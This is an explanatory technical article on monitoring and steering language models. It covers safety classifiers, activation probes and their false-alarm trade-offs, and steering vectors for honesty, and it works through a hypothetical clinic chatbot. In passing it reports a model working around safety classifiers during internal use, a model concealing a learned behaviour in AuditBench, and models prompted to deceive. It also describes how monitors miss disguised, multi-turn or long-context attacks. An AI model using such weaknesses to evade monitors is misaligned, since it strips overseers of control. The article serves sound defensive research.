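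The software also needs a rule for what to do when the monitor fails or takes too long. For the clinic, giving the fixed answer is a sensible default.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's first system, from early 2025, shows how much the threshold and the policy affect the false-alarm rate. The prototype used two classifiers fine-tuned from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one for inputs and one for streamed replies, to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate that outside testers spent more than 3,000 hours on it, and none got detailed answers to all ten test questions. But the prototype also refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, far too much for a public service.

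For the next version, the team used a policy limited to chemical weapons, added many more categories of permitted content and switched to the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. It then tried different pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most harmful requests while staying within set limits on wrongful refusals. For example, refusals on longer WildChat conversations could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points.

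With the classifiers, the model blocked more than 95% of a deliberately difficult set of harmful requests, compared with 14% without them. The refusal rate in a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

Those figures are now out of date. Cunningham and colleagues ran a later system in shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, and it flagged 0.05% of requests. It also needed far less computation, mainly because a probe screened the traffic and passed only suspicious exchanges to a text classifier.

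### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic offers the same underlying model as two products, Fable and Mythos, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026). Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to everyone. Organisations doing defensive security or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Mythos's more permissive safeguards as the only difference between the two.

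Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes classifiers that check both requests and outputs. When a classifier flags either one, the system tells the user and sends the request to a less capable model. Anthropic set the classifiers to flag some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this a "safety margin" and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

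SC Media reported that the safeguards blocked every offensive cyber task in tests that used straightforward requests. The fallback also limits what users can get. Anthropic says Fable 5 performed about as well as the older Claude Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests, because Opus 4.8 answered the flagged requests.

Anthropic has since repaired the monitors themselves. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported that Fable 5 had carried out a security task that its monitor should have blocked. Within about three weeks of the model's release, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported behaviour in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

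The biology monitor had the opposite problem. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests going to a weaker model, and it expected many false alarms. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the policy to spell out harmless uses, asked experts to comment, created new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model fell by about 85%. Questions about symptoms and laboratory results now usually reach Fable, while those Anthropic considers open to misuse, including some in toxicology, still go to Claude Opus 5.

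Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests, but it gives no detection rate for either version. The 85% figure therefore means that far fewer users are diverted, but it doesn't measure how much the change reduced protection. A clinic that rents such a model also has to deal with the provider's false alarms, which it can't fix by adjusting its own monitor.

### What a monitor cannot do

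A monitor can block the faulty reply about tomorrow's appointment, but the correct reply has to be prewritten or come from another model or a person. If the monitor catches 95% of faulty replies and the replacement is correct 80% of the time, the correction rate is 76%.

A monitor may also miss a fault that its policy doesn't describe. The 2025 chemical-weapons policy listed requests for help hacking into hospitals as ones its classifier should let through, because they had nothing to do with chemistry. The clinic's monitor would likewise pass a reply that missed a stroke. Adding strokes to the policy would require new examples and another check of the threshold.

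A monitor also cannot undo an action. If the clinic's model can cancel appointments or send prescriptions, an alarm raised afterward only alerts staff to the problem. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* points out that a text monitor can check a proposed action before the software carries it out. Each check adds delay, which the clinic could limit by checking only actions that are hard to reverse.

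Some users evade monitors deliberately, and Anthropic found rare cases of Mythos 5.1 itself working around safety classifiers during internal use.

### Measuring wrongful refusals

The simplest way to measure false alarms is to run the same ordinary requests with and without the monitor and have someone read those that only the monitored system refuses. A low overall rate can include a much higher rate for a small group of requests. If toxicology questions make up 1% of traffic and account for all the false alarms, an overall rate of 0.05% means that the monitor wrongly stops 5% of them. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers increased refusals more noticeably for harmless chemistry questions than for ordinary traffic. The clinic should therefore measure the rate for each group in its test kit.

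Refusals can also make the system less useful. The paired Claude models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, have the same weights, so they can be compared directly. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. Anthropic attributed the gap to cybersecurity safeguards triggered by tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Any team can make the same comparison by switching off its monitor in a test environment.

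Complaints and appeals can reveal cases that a test set lacks, but only if people know that a monitor intervened. After Fable 5 returned in July 2026, some users thought it had become less capable. According to paddo, an outside tester found that the weights were unchanged and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic had also made some of Fable 5's safeguards invisible at first, so that it could target them more narrowly and cause fewer false alarms. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a statement in which the company called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Anthropic made the safeguards visible, warned that this would cause more false alarms while it improved the classifiers, and told users how to report a mistaken flag.

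## Probes that read the model's activations

A probe needs no second reading because it works on activations the clinic's model has already computed. Turning them into a score takes a few thousand multiplications.

### Training a probe

Suppose the clinic wants a probe that recognises messages describing an emergency. The team would go through these steps:

1. Label each message 1 if it describes an emergency and 0 if it doesn't, then divide the messages into training, validation and test sets.
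2. Run every message through the frozen model and save the residual stream after each layer. In Qwen 2.5 7B, each token at each layer gives a vector *h* of 3,584 numbers.
3. Reduce each message to one vector, for example by averaging over its tokens.
4. Fit a logistic classifier to the training messages.
5. Repeat this for several layers and keep the layer that works best on the validation messages.
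6. Set the threshold on ordinary traffic, as for a monitor, and measure the detection rate on the test messages.

The classifier is a single formula:

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

The probe multiplies each activation by a weight from the list *w*, sums the results and adds a constant *b*. The function σ turns this total into a probability *p* that the message is an emergency. Totals of −2, 0 and 3 give probabilities of 0.12, 0.5 and 0.95. Training adjusts *w* and *b* to make the average penalty as small as possible. The penalty is −ln *p* for an emergency and −ln(1 − *p*) for any other message, so confident mistakes get the largest penalties. An emergency scored at 0.5 has a penalty of 0.7, and one scored at 0.01 has a penalty of 4.6.

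Storing the activations of 2,000 messages of 400 tokens each across all 28 layers takes about 160 GB at two bytes per number. Averaging over each message's tokens reduces this to 0.4 GB.

This classifier has 3,585 adjustable numbers. With fewer training messages than that, it can nearly always separate the two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random. Its score on the training messages therefore doesn't show whether it has learned a real difference between the groups. The team should add a penalty for large weights, which makes memorising harder.

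There will be few real emergencies to train on but many ordinary messages. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested this situation on spam and honesty detection. Probes trained on a few positive examples and many negative ones made better use of the positives, on average, than probes trained on equal numbers of each. A clinic with 30 emergencies should therefore keep its thousands of routine messages in the training set.

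The choice of layers depends on the model and the amount of data. Google DeepMind used one layer from the middle of Gemini, while Reflection AI compared three layers of its own model. Anthropic joined the activations of every layer into one vector, and its probe let more attacks through when it used fewer layers. A probe that used all of Qwen's layers this way would have about 100,000 weights, which is a lot to fit with a few hundred messages.

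If the clinic has some computing power to spare, it can add a question such as "Does this message describe an emergency?" before reading the activations. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) recommends this kind of prompted probe because it needs fewer labelled examples and works well on new data.

The labels also determine what an alarm means. This probe flags emergencies, including those the model answers correctly. The software must therefore also check the reply, or do something harmless when the reply is right, such as showing the clinicians' fixed answer above it.

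### Combining the scores of many tokens

A probe can also score each token separately, which it must do to raise an alarm while the model is still writing. The software then needs a rule for turning the scores into one decision.

Suppose the parent describes the swallowed tablets in 10 tokens, each with a total of 6 before σ, and every other token has a total of −2. In a 40-token message, the average is 0 and *p* is 0.5. In a 1,000-token conversation with the same 10 tokens, the average is −1.92 and *p* is 0.13. Without those tokens, *p* would be 0.12, so almost any threshold that catches this conversation will also flag harmless ones.

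Taking the maximum solves that problem, because the highest score is 6 however long the text is. But a longer text contains more harmless tokens that could score highly by accident. If one in 100,000 does, independently of the others, taking the maximum causes a false alarm on 0.04% of 40-token messages, 9.5% of 10,000-token conversations and practically every text of 900,000 tokens.

A compromise is to average over a short window and take the highest average. With a window of 16 tokens, the parent's 10 tokens give (10 × 6 − 6 × 2) / 16 = 3, or a *p* of 0.95. A single stray token with a score of 6 gives −1.5, or 0.18. A moving average that mixes each new token's score with the previous average works similarly but stores only one number.

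An attention probe learns two lists of weights, one to compute each token's importance and one to compute its score. It then averages the scores, weighted by importance. This helps in short texts, but the combined weight of the unimportant tokens grows with the length of the text. If 10 relevant tokens each count 20 times as much as any other token, they make up 17% of the total weight in a 1,000-token conversation and 0.02% in a 900,000-token one.

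A recurrent probe keeps a small set of numbers as a running memory and updates it at every token. Its score can then depend on earlier tokens, and the computation per token doesn't grow with the length of the text.

### From short inputs to long ones

Google DeepMind measured these differences in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, while developing probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The team trained most of its probes only on short inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash, because including long ones cost 22 times as much. To test the probes on long inputs, it surrounded requests with code from public repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the harmful ones, the request came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

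| How the probe combines tokens | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Moving average, then maximum | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Sum of 20 separate maxima | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Attention within 10-token windows, then maximum | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, with long inputs in training | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
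| No probe: Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The mean probe caught 86% of the short attacks and less than 1% of the long ones. Testing it only on short inputs would not have revealed this failure. The maximum probe's results depended heavily on the rest of its design, and five versions of it flagged between 1.9% and 82.1% of harmless long prompts.

Each row reflects one threshold, which the team chose by minimising a weighted error on separate validation data. A false alarm on an ordinary request counted ten times as much as a missed attack, because nearly all of Google's traffic is harmless. A clinic would weigh a missed emergency far more heavily and end up with a lower threshold.

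The team selected the windowed attention probe for further experiments. It had trained every design from 100 random starting points, but keeping the best run usually lowered the weighted error by only about 0.3 percentage points. Switching from the mean probe to the best design lowered the weighted error from 6.4% to 2.5%.

The window had solved the problem of length, but the selected probe still missed 26% of attacks that built up over several turns and 42% of those that another model had disguised as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash, given the text and a prompt, missed 14% and 21%, respectively. Google has since put probes based on this work into public versions of Gemini.

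A parent may paste in a discharge letter or continue a conversation from last month, so the clinic's inputs can be long, though they won't reach 900,000 tokens. The test kit should include the same emergency on its own and at the start, middle and end of a long text.

### Training on labels for whole exchanges

A probe that scores a reply as it streams may score harmless text too high if each label in its training data covers a whole exchange. For example, two exchanges can open with the same harmless sentences before one turns to making a weapon. Ordinary training pulls the score for the shared opening towards 50%, because half the examples with that opening are labelled "harmful".

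Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic changed the training penalty to avoid this. They average the scores over 16 tokens and give each position a weight that grows exponentially with its average. In the setting they used, a position with a score of 3 counts about 150 times as much as one with −2. The probe then incurs almost no penalty for giving the shared opening a low score, but a large one for a confident alarm in a harmless exchange. Averaging and weighting together worked better than either alone.

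They trained the probe on activations from Claude Sonnet 4 and tested it on about 7,000 exchanges in which human testers had tried to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The training data included no exchanges from these testers. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of WildChat, the probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks. It did nearly as well as a text classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 and better than a text classifier about a third of that size. But the researchers cut the exchanges to at most 20,000 tokens, so the test doesn't cover inputs as long as those on which Google's mean probe failed.

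By one calculation, a probe on every layer of the open-weight Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 operations per token. Running the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a text classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

### Screening in two stages

Because a probe costs so little, it can check all the traffic and leave a slower, more accurate monitor to read only what it flags. In the earlier example, a monitor checked a million requests, 100 of them harmful, and raised 95 true alarms and about 5,000 false ones. Suppose a second stage reads those 5,095 exchanges, keeping 90% of the true alarms and 2% of the false ones:

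- True alarms: 95 × 0.90 = 85.5
- False alarms: 5,000 × 0.02 = 100
- Share of alarms that are right: 85.5 / 185.5 = 46%

The share was 1.9% before. At two minutes each, a nurse could review the remaining alarms in about 6 hours instead of 170. However, the system now catches between 85 and 86 of the 100 harmful requests instead of 95.

A first-stage alarm only sends the exchange on for a second check, so the first threshold can be lowered to recover some of the lost cases. Suppose the probe flags 5.5% of traffic and catches 99 of the 100 harmful requests. The same second stage would then keep 89 true alarms and about 1,100 false ones, so only 7.5% of the remaining alarms would be correct. To get back to 46%, it could keep only 0.19% of the first stage's false alarms.

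Anthropic's later system comes close to this. In the trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a text classifier. Of every million exchanges, about 55,000 got this second check and 500 were finally flagged. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the system uses about a fortieth of the compute needed to run their single classifier on every exchange. Hired testers attacked the system for about 1,700 hours and found one serious weakness.

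The second stage helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. On the testers' exchanges, the scores of Anthropic's probe and text classifier agreed less closely than those of two text classifiers did. The final score for a suspicious exchange therefore weights the probe's score at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45. The 2% in the arithmetic above must be measured on exchanges that the probe has flagged. A test on ordinary traffic would make the second stage look better than it is, because most of that traffic is easy to classify.

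In the Gemini study, the probe decided alone when its score fell below a low threshold or above a high one, and a prompted language model decided the cases in between. The probe combined with Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone and cost about a fiftieth as much, although the margins of error overlapped for most settings.

The second check can be an extended probe instead of a language model. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) starts with an ordinary linear probe on the average activations. If the probe's probability is too close to 0.5, the method adds terms that multiply activations together, which can pick up combinations that a weighted sum misses. On some models and some types of harmful prompt, these terms raised accuracy by up to 10% over the linear probe. They use the same stored activations, so no model has to process the text again.

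OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a longer chain for handling misbehaviour by the company's own models. Activation probes come first, followed by a model that reviews what they flag, two stages of automated investigation and a human response.

### Finding the harmful part of a long session

Reflection AI's Iris Cyber Probe is designed to detect harmful steps in long sessions where a model works as an agent, running commands and reading the results. According to *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, the company trained it on 52,387 sessions from its own model, Beam, and other sources, with more than a million labelled chunks. Iris is a recurrent probe with about 350,000 parameters that reads activations from one of Beam's layers. The main test used 6,282 other sessions, drawn from real use, simulated attacks and outside suppliers'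 data.

The company set the thresholds for Iris and for the text monitor Kimi K3 so that each would flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions.

| Result on the main test | Iris | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks caught | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless chunks flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Harmful sessions caught | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% |

Iris's lead of 20 percentage points on chunks shrinks to 1.5 points on whole sessions, where one alarm anywhere counts as a success. Iris was therefore much better at locating the harmful part of a session, but only slightly better at detecting that a session contained one. Part of its lead on chunks came from flagging more chunks overall, both harmful and harmless.

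The text monitor, Kimi K3, did better on short, isolated requests when false alarms had to be rare. With stricter thresholds, Iris caught 67.6% of 1,000 harmful requests and wrongly flagged 15 of 750 harmless ones, while Kimi K3 caught 57.6% and wrongly flagged one. In traffic where harmful requests are rare, the difference in false alarms would matter more than the difference in detection. Iris flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless programming sessions, a far lower rate than in the main test, where the harmless sessions were harder.

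Iris's alarms didn't always come in time. Of the 2,828 harmful sessions, it first raised an alarm before the first harmful chunk in 279, during that chunk in 1,586 and after it in 795. It missed the other 168.

Labelling chunks rather than whole sessions accounted for most of the improvement in locating harmful requests. The researchers trained otherwise identical probes on each kind of label and compared them using a version of AUROC that counts only false-alarm rates up to 10%. Probes trained on chunk labels scored about 0.90 at finding harmful requests, while those trained on session labels scored about 0.64. Session labels were slightly better for deciding whether a session contained any harm, so a clinic that only wants to send whole conversations to a nurse can skip labelling chunks.

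A developer can start with a simpler probe that scores each token separately. With 10,000 labelled chunks, Reflection AI's recurrent probe did about as well as this simpler kind, and it did better only with more data.

Reflection AI served Beam on four GPUs, the processors that run the model, and held back each token until the probe had scored it. With 64 simultaneous users, running the probe on a fifth GPU reduced total output by 0.6%, and output per GPU fell by about 20% because five GPUs were now doing the work of four. When the probe shared one of the four GPUs instead, output fell by 4.8% and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

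The company also replayed an automated attacker's successful attacks on Beam. If every attack that Iris flagged by the end of the reply is counted as blocked, the success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. The attacker got no feedback from Iris, so an attacker who could see which attempts Iris blocked might do better.

### What the probe may have learned instead

A probe learns whatever separates the two groups of training examples. If most of the clinic's emergency messages mention tablets and most of its routine messages don't, a probe that detects mentions of tablets will do well in training and on any test set with the same imbalance.

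| What the probe may have learned | How it could happen at the clinic | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The topic | Most emergencies in the data involve medicines | Test on harmless questions about medicines and on emergencies without any |
| The wording | Worried parents write "please help" | Reword emergencies calmly and routine requests urgently |
| The source of the data | Clinicians invented the emergencies, while patients wrote the rest | Test on a source that wasn't used in training |
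| The individual examples | Versions of one incident are in both training and test sets | Shuffle the labels between incidents and train again |

With shuffled labels, the AUROC on the test set should fall to about 0.5. If it stays clearly higher, the probe is recognising incidents it has already seen. A classifier that only counts words is another useful comparison. If its AUROC matches the probe's, the probe's result is no evidence that the probe detects anything beyond vocabulary.

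A probe can perform much worse on text from a new source. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) trained probes to predict language learners' proficiency from their writing. On texts from the collections used in training, the average agreement with the true scores was 0.587, where 1 is perfect. On new collections, it fell to 0.379, only 0.043 above a simple baseline. The paper attributes the drop to the probes picking up the language and topic of the texts.

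The probes for misuse also show signs of confusing topic with intent. Google's selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short requests but 6.7% of harmless security questions, such as how attackers breached the credit agency Equifax in 2017. Text monitors can make the same mistake, as Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 14% of those questions. Cunningham and colleagues' probe flagged harmless science requests more often than their text classifiers did.

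Iris flagged 0.8% of chunks in harmless sessions but 21% of the chunks labeled harmless in harmful sessions. It may have been reacting to the overall subject of the session. Some of the labels may also have been wrong, since a language model assigned them. When the researchers read some of the flagged chunks, many appeared to contain something harmful. A team that finds a gap like this should have people relabel a sample before retraining the probe.

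A probe that has learned the right property can still give slightly different results once deployed. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) varied the numerical precision and the number of requests processed together. Accuracy changed by at most 0.47 percentage points on prompts and 2.35 on generated text, where the model sometimes wrote different words. Updating the model's weights is a much bigger change, so the probe needs to be tested again afterward.

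### Information the model may not use

A high AUROC on well-controlled data shows that a classifier can recover the information from the activations, but not that the model uses the information when it writes the reply. The probe is trained to match activations with labels, which doesn't test how the later layers respond to those activations.

For example, suppose one of the 3,584 numbers in the residual stream is high for emergencies and low for everything else, but the weights in every later layer multiply it by zero. A probe that reads this number will identify emergencies perfectly, but changing the number won't change any reply. In a real model the information is usually spread over many numbers, some of which affect the output more than others, and you can't tell which from the probe's weights.

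To test whether the activations a probe reads affect the model's reply, someone has to change them and see whether the reply changes. Basu and colleagues did this in their clinical test, and steering the activations left most of the missed hazards uncorrected.

A probe can serve as an alarm even if the model doesn't use the information the probe detects, because the nurse receives the parent's message either way. But if the team wants to use the probe's weights *w* as a steering vector, a direction that detects emergencies well may do little to change the advice.

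## Building and applying a steering vector

Suppose the clinic's model reassures patients too readily, whatever they write about. To steer it, the team needs a direction from reassuring replies towards frank ones, a layer to apply it at, and a strength.

*Steering Without Side Effects* (Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2024) traces steering to 2022 work on the small model GPT-2. Three methods from 2023 set the pattern for most later studies. Activation addition took the difference between a model's activations on contrasting prompts and added it during generation, without any training. Inference-time intervention trained probes on attention heads, the separate units in each attention step, and shifted the outputs of the heads with the most accurate probes. Contrastive activation addition averaged the difference over many pairs of examples, so the direction depended less on the wording of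 any one pair.

### Contrasting examples

Each pair of examples should differ only in the behaviour to be changed. If the frank replies are also longer, the vector will partly encode length.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, by Niklas Herbster and colleagues, shows one way to control this. To find a direction for honesty, the researchers wrote 50 scenarios in which an affected user asks about a mistake the model made in an earlier session, such as missing a security flaw in a code review. They then had the model itself write an honest and a dishonest reply to each, using two system prompts that were identical except for a closing instruction to report truthfully or to deflect. The clinic could do the same with real patient messages, ending one prompt with "say plainly how serious this could be" and the other with "put the patient at ease".

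A team can build a steering vector from examples that the model didn't write. In *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) examined how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had stopped a small Qwen model from repeating itself in mathematics. Astra had changed the model's weights, which they show amounts to steering with a strength that depends on the input. It had built the steering direction from short invented texts with and without repetition, and these worked substantially better than Qwen's own output. A team can try both kinds of example with little effort.

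Fifty pairs may be too few to give a stable direction. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that vectors built from 5 to 30 random examples of the same behaviour varied widely, while those built from 200 to 500 were almost identical. Vectors built from seven different example formats, some with added instructions or demonstrations, often pointed in quite different directions but worked about equally well.

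If nobody can write examples, a single neuron's vector may work instead. Each neuron in a feed-forward network adds a fixed vector to the residual stream when active. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by what activated them and what they contributed to the output. They found that these neurons' vectors steered open-weight models about as well as trained methods.

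### From examples to a direction

The team averages the activations of each reply's tokens at one layer. The simplest direction is the average for the frank replies minus the average for the reassuring ones.

Suppose the layer had only two activations per token. If the reassuring replies average (1.2, 1.6) and the frank ones (2.4, 3.2), the difference is (1.2, 1.6). Dividing this by its length, 2, gives the unit direction *v* = (0.6, 0.8). A token's projection, its position along this direction, is the sum of each activation times the matching number in *v*. The two averages have projections of 2 and 4, so the midpoint, 3, is a natural boundary between the groups.

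The team can also train a probe on the same activations and use its weights as the direction. Herbster and colleagues did this because a probe also supplies the boundary. The two methods gave nearly the same direction for honesty in Llama-3.3-70B, with an average cosine similarity of 0.94 across layers (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones). In Qwen3.6-27B, where honest and dishonest replies overlapped more, the similarity was 0.80.

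*Genesis Steering* (2026) proves that the shortest way across a probe's boundary is along the probe's direction, which is perpendicular to the boundary. A token at (2, 1) has a projection of 2, so it reaches the boundary after moving a distance of 1 along *v*. Changing only its first number would take a move of 1.67. The later layers may still barely respond to the move along *v*.

### Where to steer

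The best layer varies between models, so the team has to test several. Herbster and colleagues tried all 80 layers of Llama and got the most honest replies at layer 26, about a third of the way through. In Qwen3.6-27B, the best was layer 32 of 64. Testing all 80 layers at five strengths with 112 prompts takes 44,800 replies. The differences between layers were large and the best layers were towards the middle, so testing ten layers with 30 prompts at the same five strengths, which takes 1,500 replies, may be enough.

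The team also has to decide which tokens to steer. Herbster and colleagues told Llama to be dishonest and then applied uniform steering. Steering only the reply tokens raised its honesty score from 24 to 38 out of 100. Steering the prompt tokens as well raised the score to 75, possibly because this weakened the dishonest instruction before the model began to write.

Some methods steer individual attention heads instead of the residual stream. *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of choosing those heads. Its new method replaces one head's output with that head's output from a contrasting prompt, then measures how much more likely the contrasting reply becomes. In Qwen-14B, steering the heads chosen this way made the model refuse requests with an average success rate of 0.46, compared with 0.20 for heads chosen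 by probes, as in inference-time intervention, and 0.25 for heads chosen at random. This result shows that a probe can be accurate on a head where steering has very little effect. In OLMo-13B, however, choosing heads by probes worked slightly better than the new method.

### Choosing the strength

A steering vector changes nothing if its strength is too low and makes the text worse if it is too high. Stickland and colleagues steered Llama 2 7B Chat towards refusing harmful requests and measured its general quality on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversational questions scored out of 10. They also tried attacking the model by writing the opening of a harmful reply for it to continue.

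| Steering strength | Attacks that succeeded | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 6.53 |
| 0.25 | 88% | 6.24 |
| 0.5 | 86% | 6.05 |
| 0.75 | 74% | 4.67 |

The last increase in strength produced most of the benefit and most of the damage. By contrast, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues found that success levelled off and then fell at higher strengths.

One way to settle the trade-off is to limit how much steering may reduce coherence. Herbster and colleagues had a language model score each reply for honesty and, separately, for coherence, which covered fluency, structure, grammar and relevance. For each method, they looked for the layer and strength that gave the highest honesty score while keeping coherence at or above 90% of its normal level. Llama normally scored 95 for coherence, so its minimum was about 85.

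### Checking against a random direction

The test kit's random control for a steering vector is a set of vectors of the same length, added at the same layer but pointing in random directions. In a space of 3,584 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given one, with a typical cosine similarity of about 0.02. With gated steering, the control should move the same tokens by the same distances and differ only in direction.

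Herbster and colleagues report no such control. This matters because steering that made the model worse at following instructions would also make it worse at following an instruction to lie. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues tested random locations instead of random directions. When they steered Qwen-14B to be less flattering, the average success rate was 0.78 with the attention heads they had selected and 0.64 with random ones, so selecting the heads accounted for only a small part of the success rate.

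The changed instruction in the test kit is an equally important control. Stickland and colleagues found that a more cautious system prompt cut the success rate of another set of attacks from 20.3% to 11.6%, while their strongest steering cut it only to 17.6%. But the prompt also made the model refuse so many harmless requests that its MT-Bench score fell to 3.54.

### Uniform and gated steering

Uniform steering adds the same vector to every token:

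*h*′ = *h* + α*dv*

Here *h* is the token's activation, *v* is the unit direction, *d* is the distance between the average activations for reassuring and frank replies, and α is the steering strength. A strength of 1 therefore moves every token's activation by *d*.

Gated steering first calculates the token's projection, ρ = *h* · *v*. If ρ is at or above the boundary *m*, the token stays as it is. Herbster and colleagues tested two rules for the tokens below the boundary.

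- **Mirror rule:** *h*′ = *h* + 2α(*m* − ρ)*v*. At a strength of 1, the token moves to the same distance on the other side of the boundary.
- **Target rule:** *h*′ = *h* + (*s* − ρ)*v*. Every token moves to the same target *s*, which lies α standard deviations beyond the average projection of the good examples.

Take a token with *h* = (2, 1), the direction *v* = (0.6, 0.8) and a boundary of 3. Its projection is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, which is 1 below the boundary. The mirror rule moves it by 2:

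(2, 1) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.2, 2.6)

Its projection is now 4. With a target of 5, the target rule moves it by 3:

(2, 1) + 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.8, 3.4)

The rules differ most for tokens just below the boundary. A token with a projection of 2.9 moves by 0.2 under the mirror rule and by 2.1 under the target rule.

| Projection before steering | After uniform steering | After the mirror rule | After the target rule |
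|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 2.9 | 4.9 | 3.1 | 5.0 |
| 4.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Uniform steering also moves the last token, which was already on the right side.

For honesty in Llama, the researchers used much higher strengths than in this example. They set α to 4 for the mirror rule, which would move a token at 2.9 by 0.8. They set α to 36 for the target rule, which puts the target 36 standard deviations beyond the average honest reply. If the standard deviation in the example were 0.5, the target would be 22 and the same token would move by 19.1.

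### Steering Llama towards honesty

The table shows how the three methods performed on Llama-3.3-70B. The second and third columns come from the researchers' own test, in which a system prompt told the model to hide its mistakes. MASK is a published test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. AlpacaEval compares each method's replies to ordinary requests with the unsteered model's, so a score of 0.50 means they did equally well.

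| Method | Honesty (0–100) | Coherence (0–100) | Honest answers on MASK | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24 | 94 | 53.6% | 0.50 |
| Uniform | 75 | 89 | 77.1% | about 0.09 |
| Target rule | 77 | 87 | 81.2% | about 0.09 |
| Mirror rule | 62 | 89 | 75.5% | about 0.42 |

With instructions to be honest and no steering, the model scored 93 for honesty, so none of the methods fully cancelled the dishonest prompt.

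On MASK, the target rule cut the share of answers that weren't honest from 46.4% to 18.8%. These totals imply a correction rate of at least 59%, but they don't show the disruption rate, because some honest answers may have become dishonest.

The most honest version of the model was also one of the two least useful on ordinary requests. A judge preferred its replies to the unsteered model's only about 9% of the time. The coherence score barely reflected this loss, since fluent and relevant text can still be a poor answer. So besides setting a limit on lost coherence, the clinic should test the steered model on ordinary requests before choosing the strength. The mirror rule is the best of the three by that standard, because it achieves most of the improvement on MASK with a much smaller loss of usefulness.

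Herbster and colleagues then tried the honesty vector on a model with a broader fault. They fine-tuned Llama on risky financial data, which made it misbehave on unrelated subjects too. Honest answers on MASK fell from 56.3% to 46.2%, and the share of misaligned replies in a separate test rose from zero to 40.7%. Steering with the vector they had built before the fine-tuning raised MASK honesty well above its original level, to 79.4% with the target rule and 74.6% with the mirror rule. It only partly repaired the model's general behaviour, as 24.2% of replies in the other test were still misaligned with the target rule and 20.8% with the mirror rule.

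The researchers also had the model play Among Us, a game in which two impostors must deceive the other players. When they steered only the impostors towards honesty, the other players' win rate rose from 49% to 95% with the target rule and to 80% with the mirror rule. The researchers attribute the rise to honesty, saying that gated steering caused no measurable loss of ability. But AlpacaEval did show a loss for the target rule, so its impostors may have played worse for that reason, and the mirror rule's 80% is better evidence that honesty made the difference.

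Steering can also help diagnose a fault. In AuditBench, an investigating model tries to discover a behaviour that another model has learned to conceal. It succeeded 42% to 44% of the time without steering and 83% to 91% of the time when it could steer the other model towards honesty.

### Why the target rule damaged ordinary answers

A gate protects ordinary answers only if their activations fall on the honest side of its boundary. Herbster and colleagues fitted their gate to honest and dishonest replies about mistakes, which don't resemble ordinary answers such as recipes or code. In Llama, the tokens of ordinary replies fell near or below the honesty boundary, so the gate treated many of them as dishonest.

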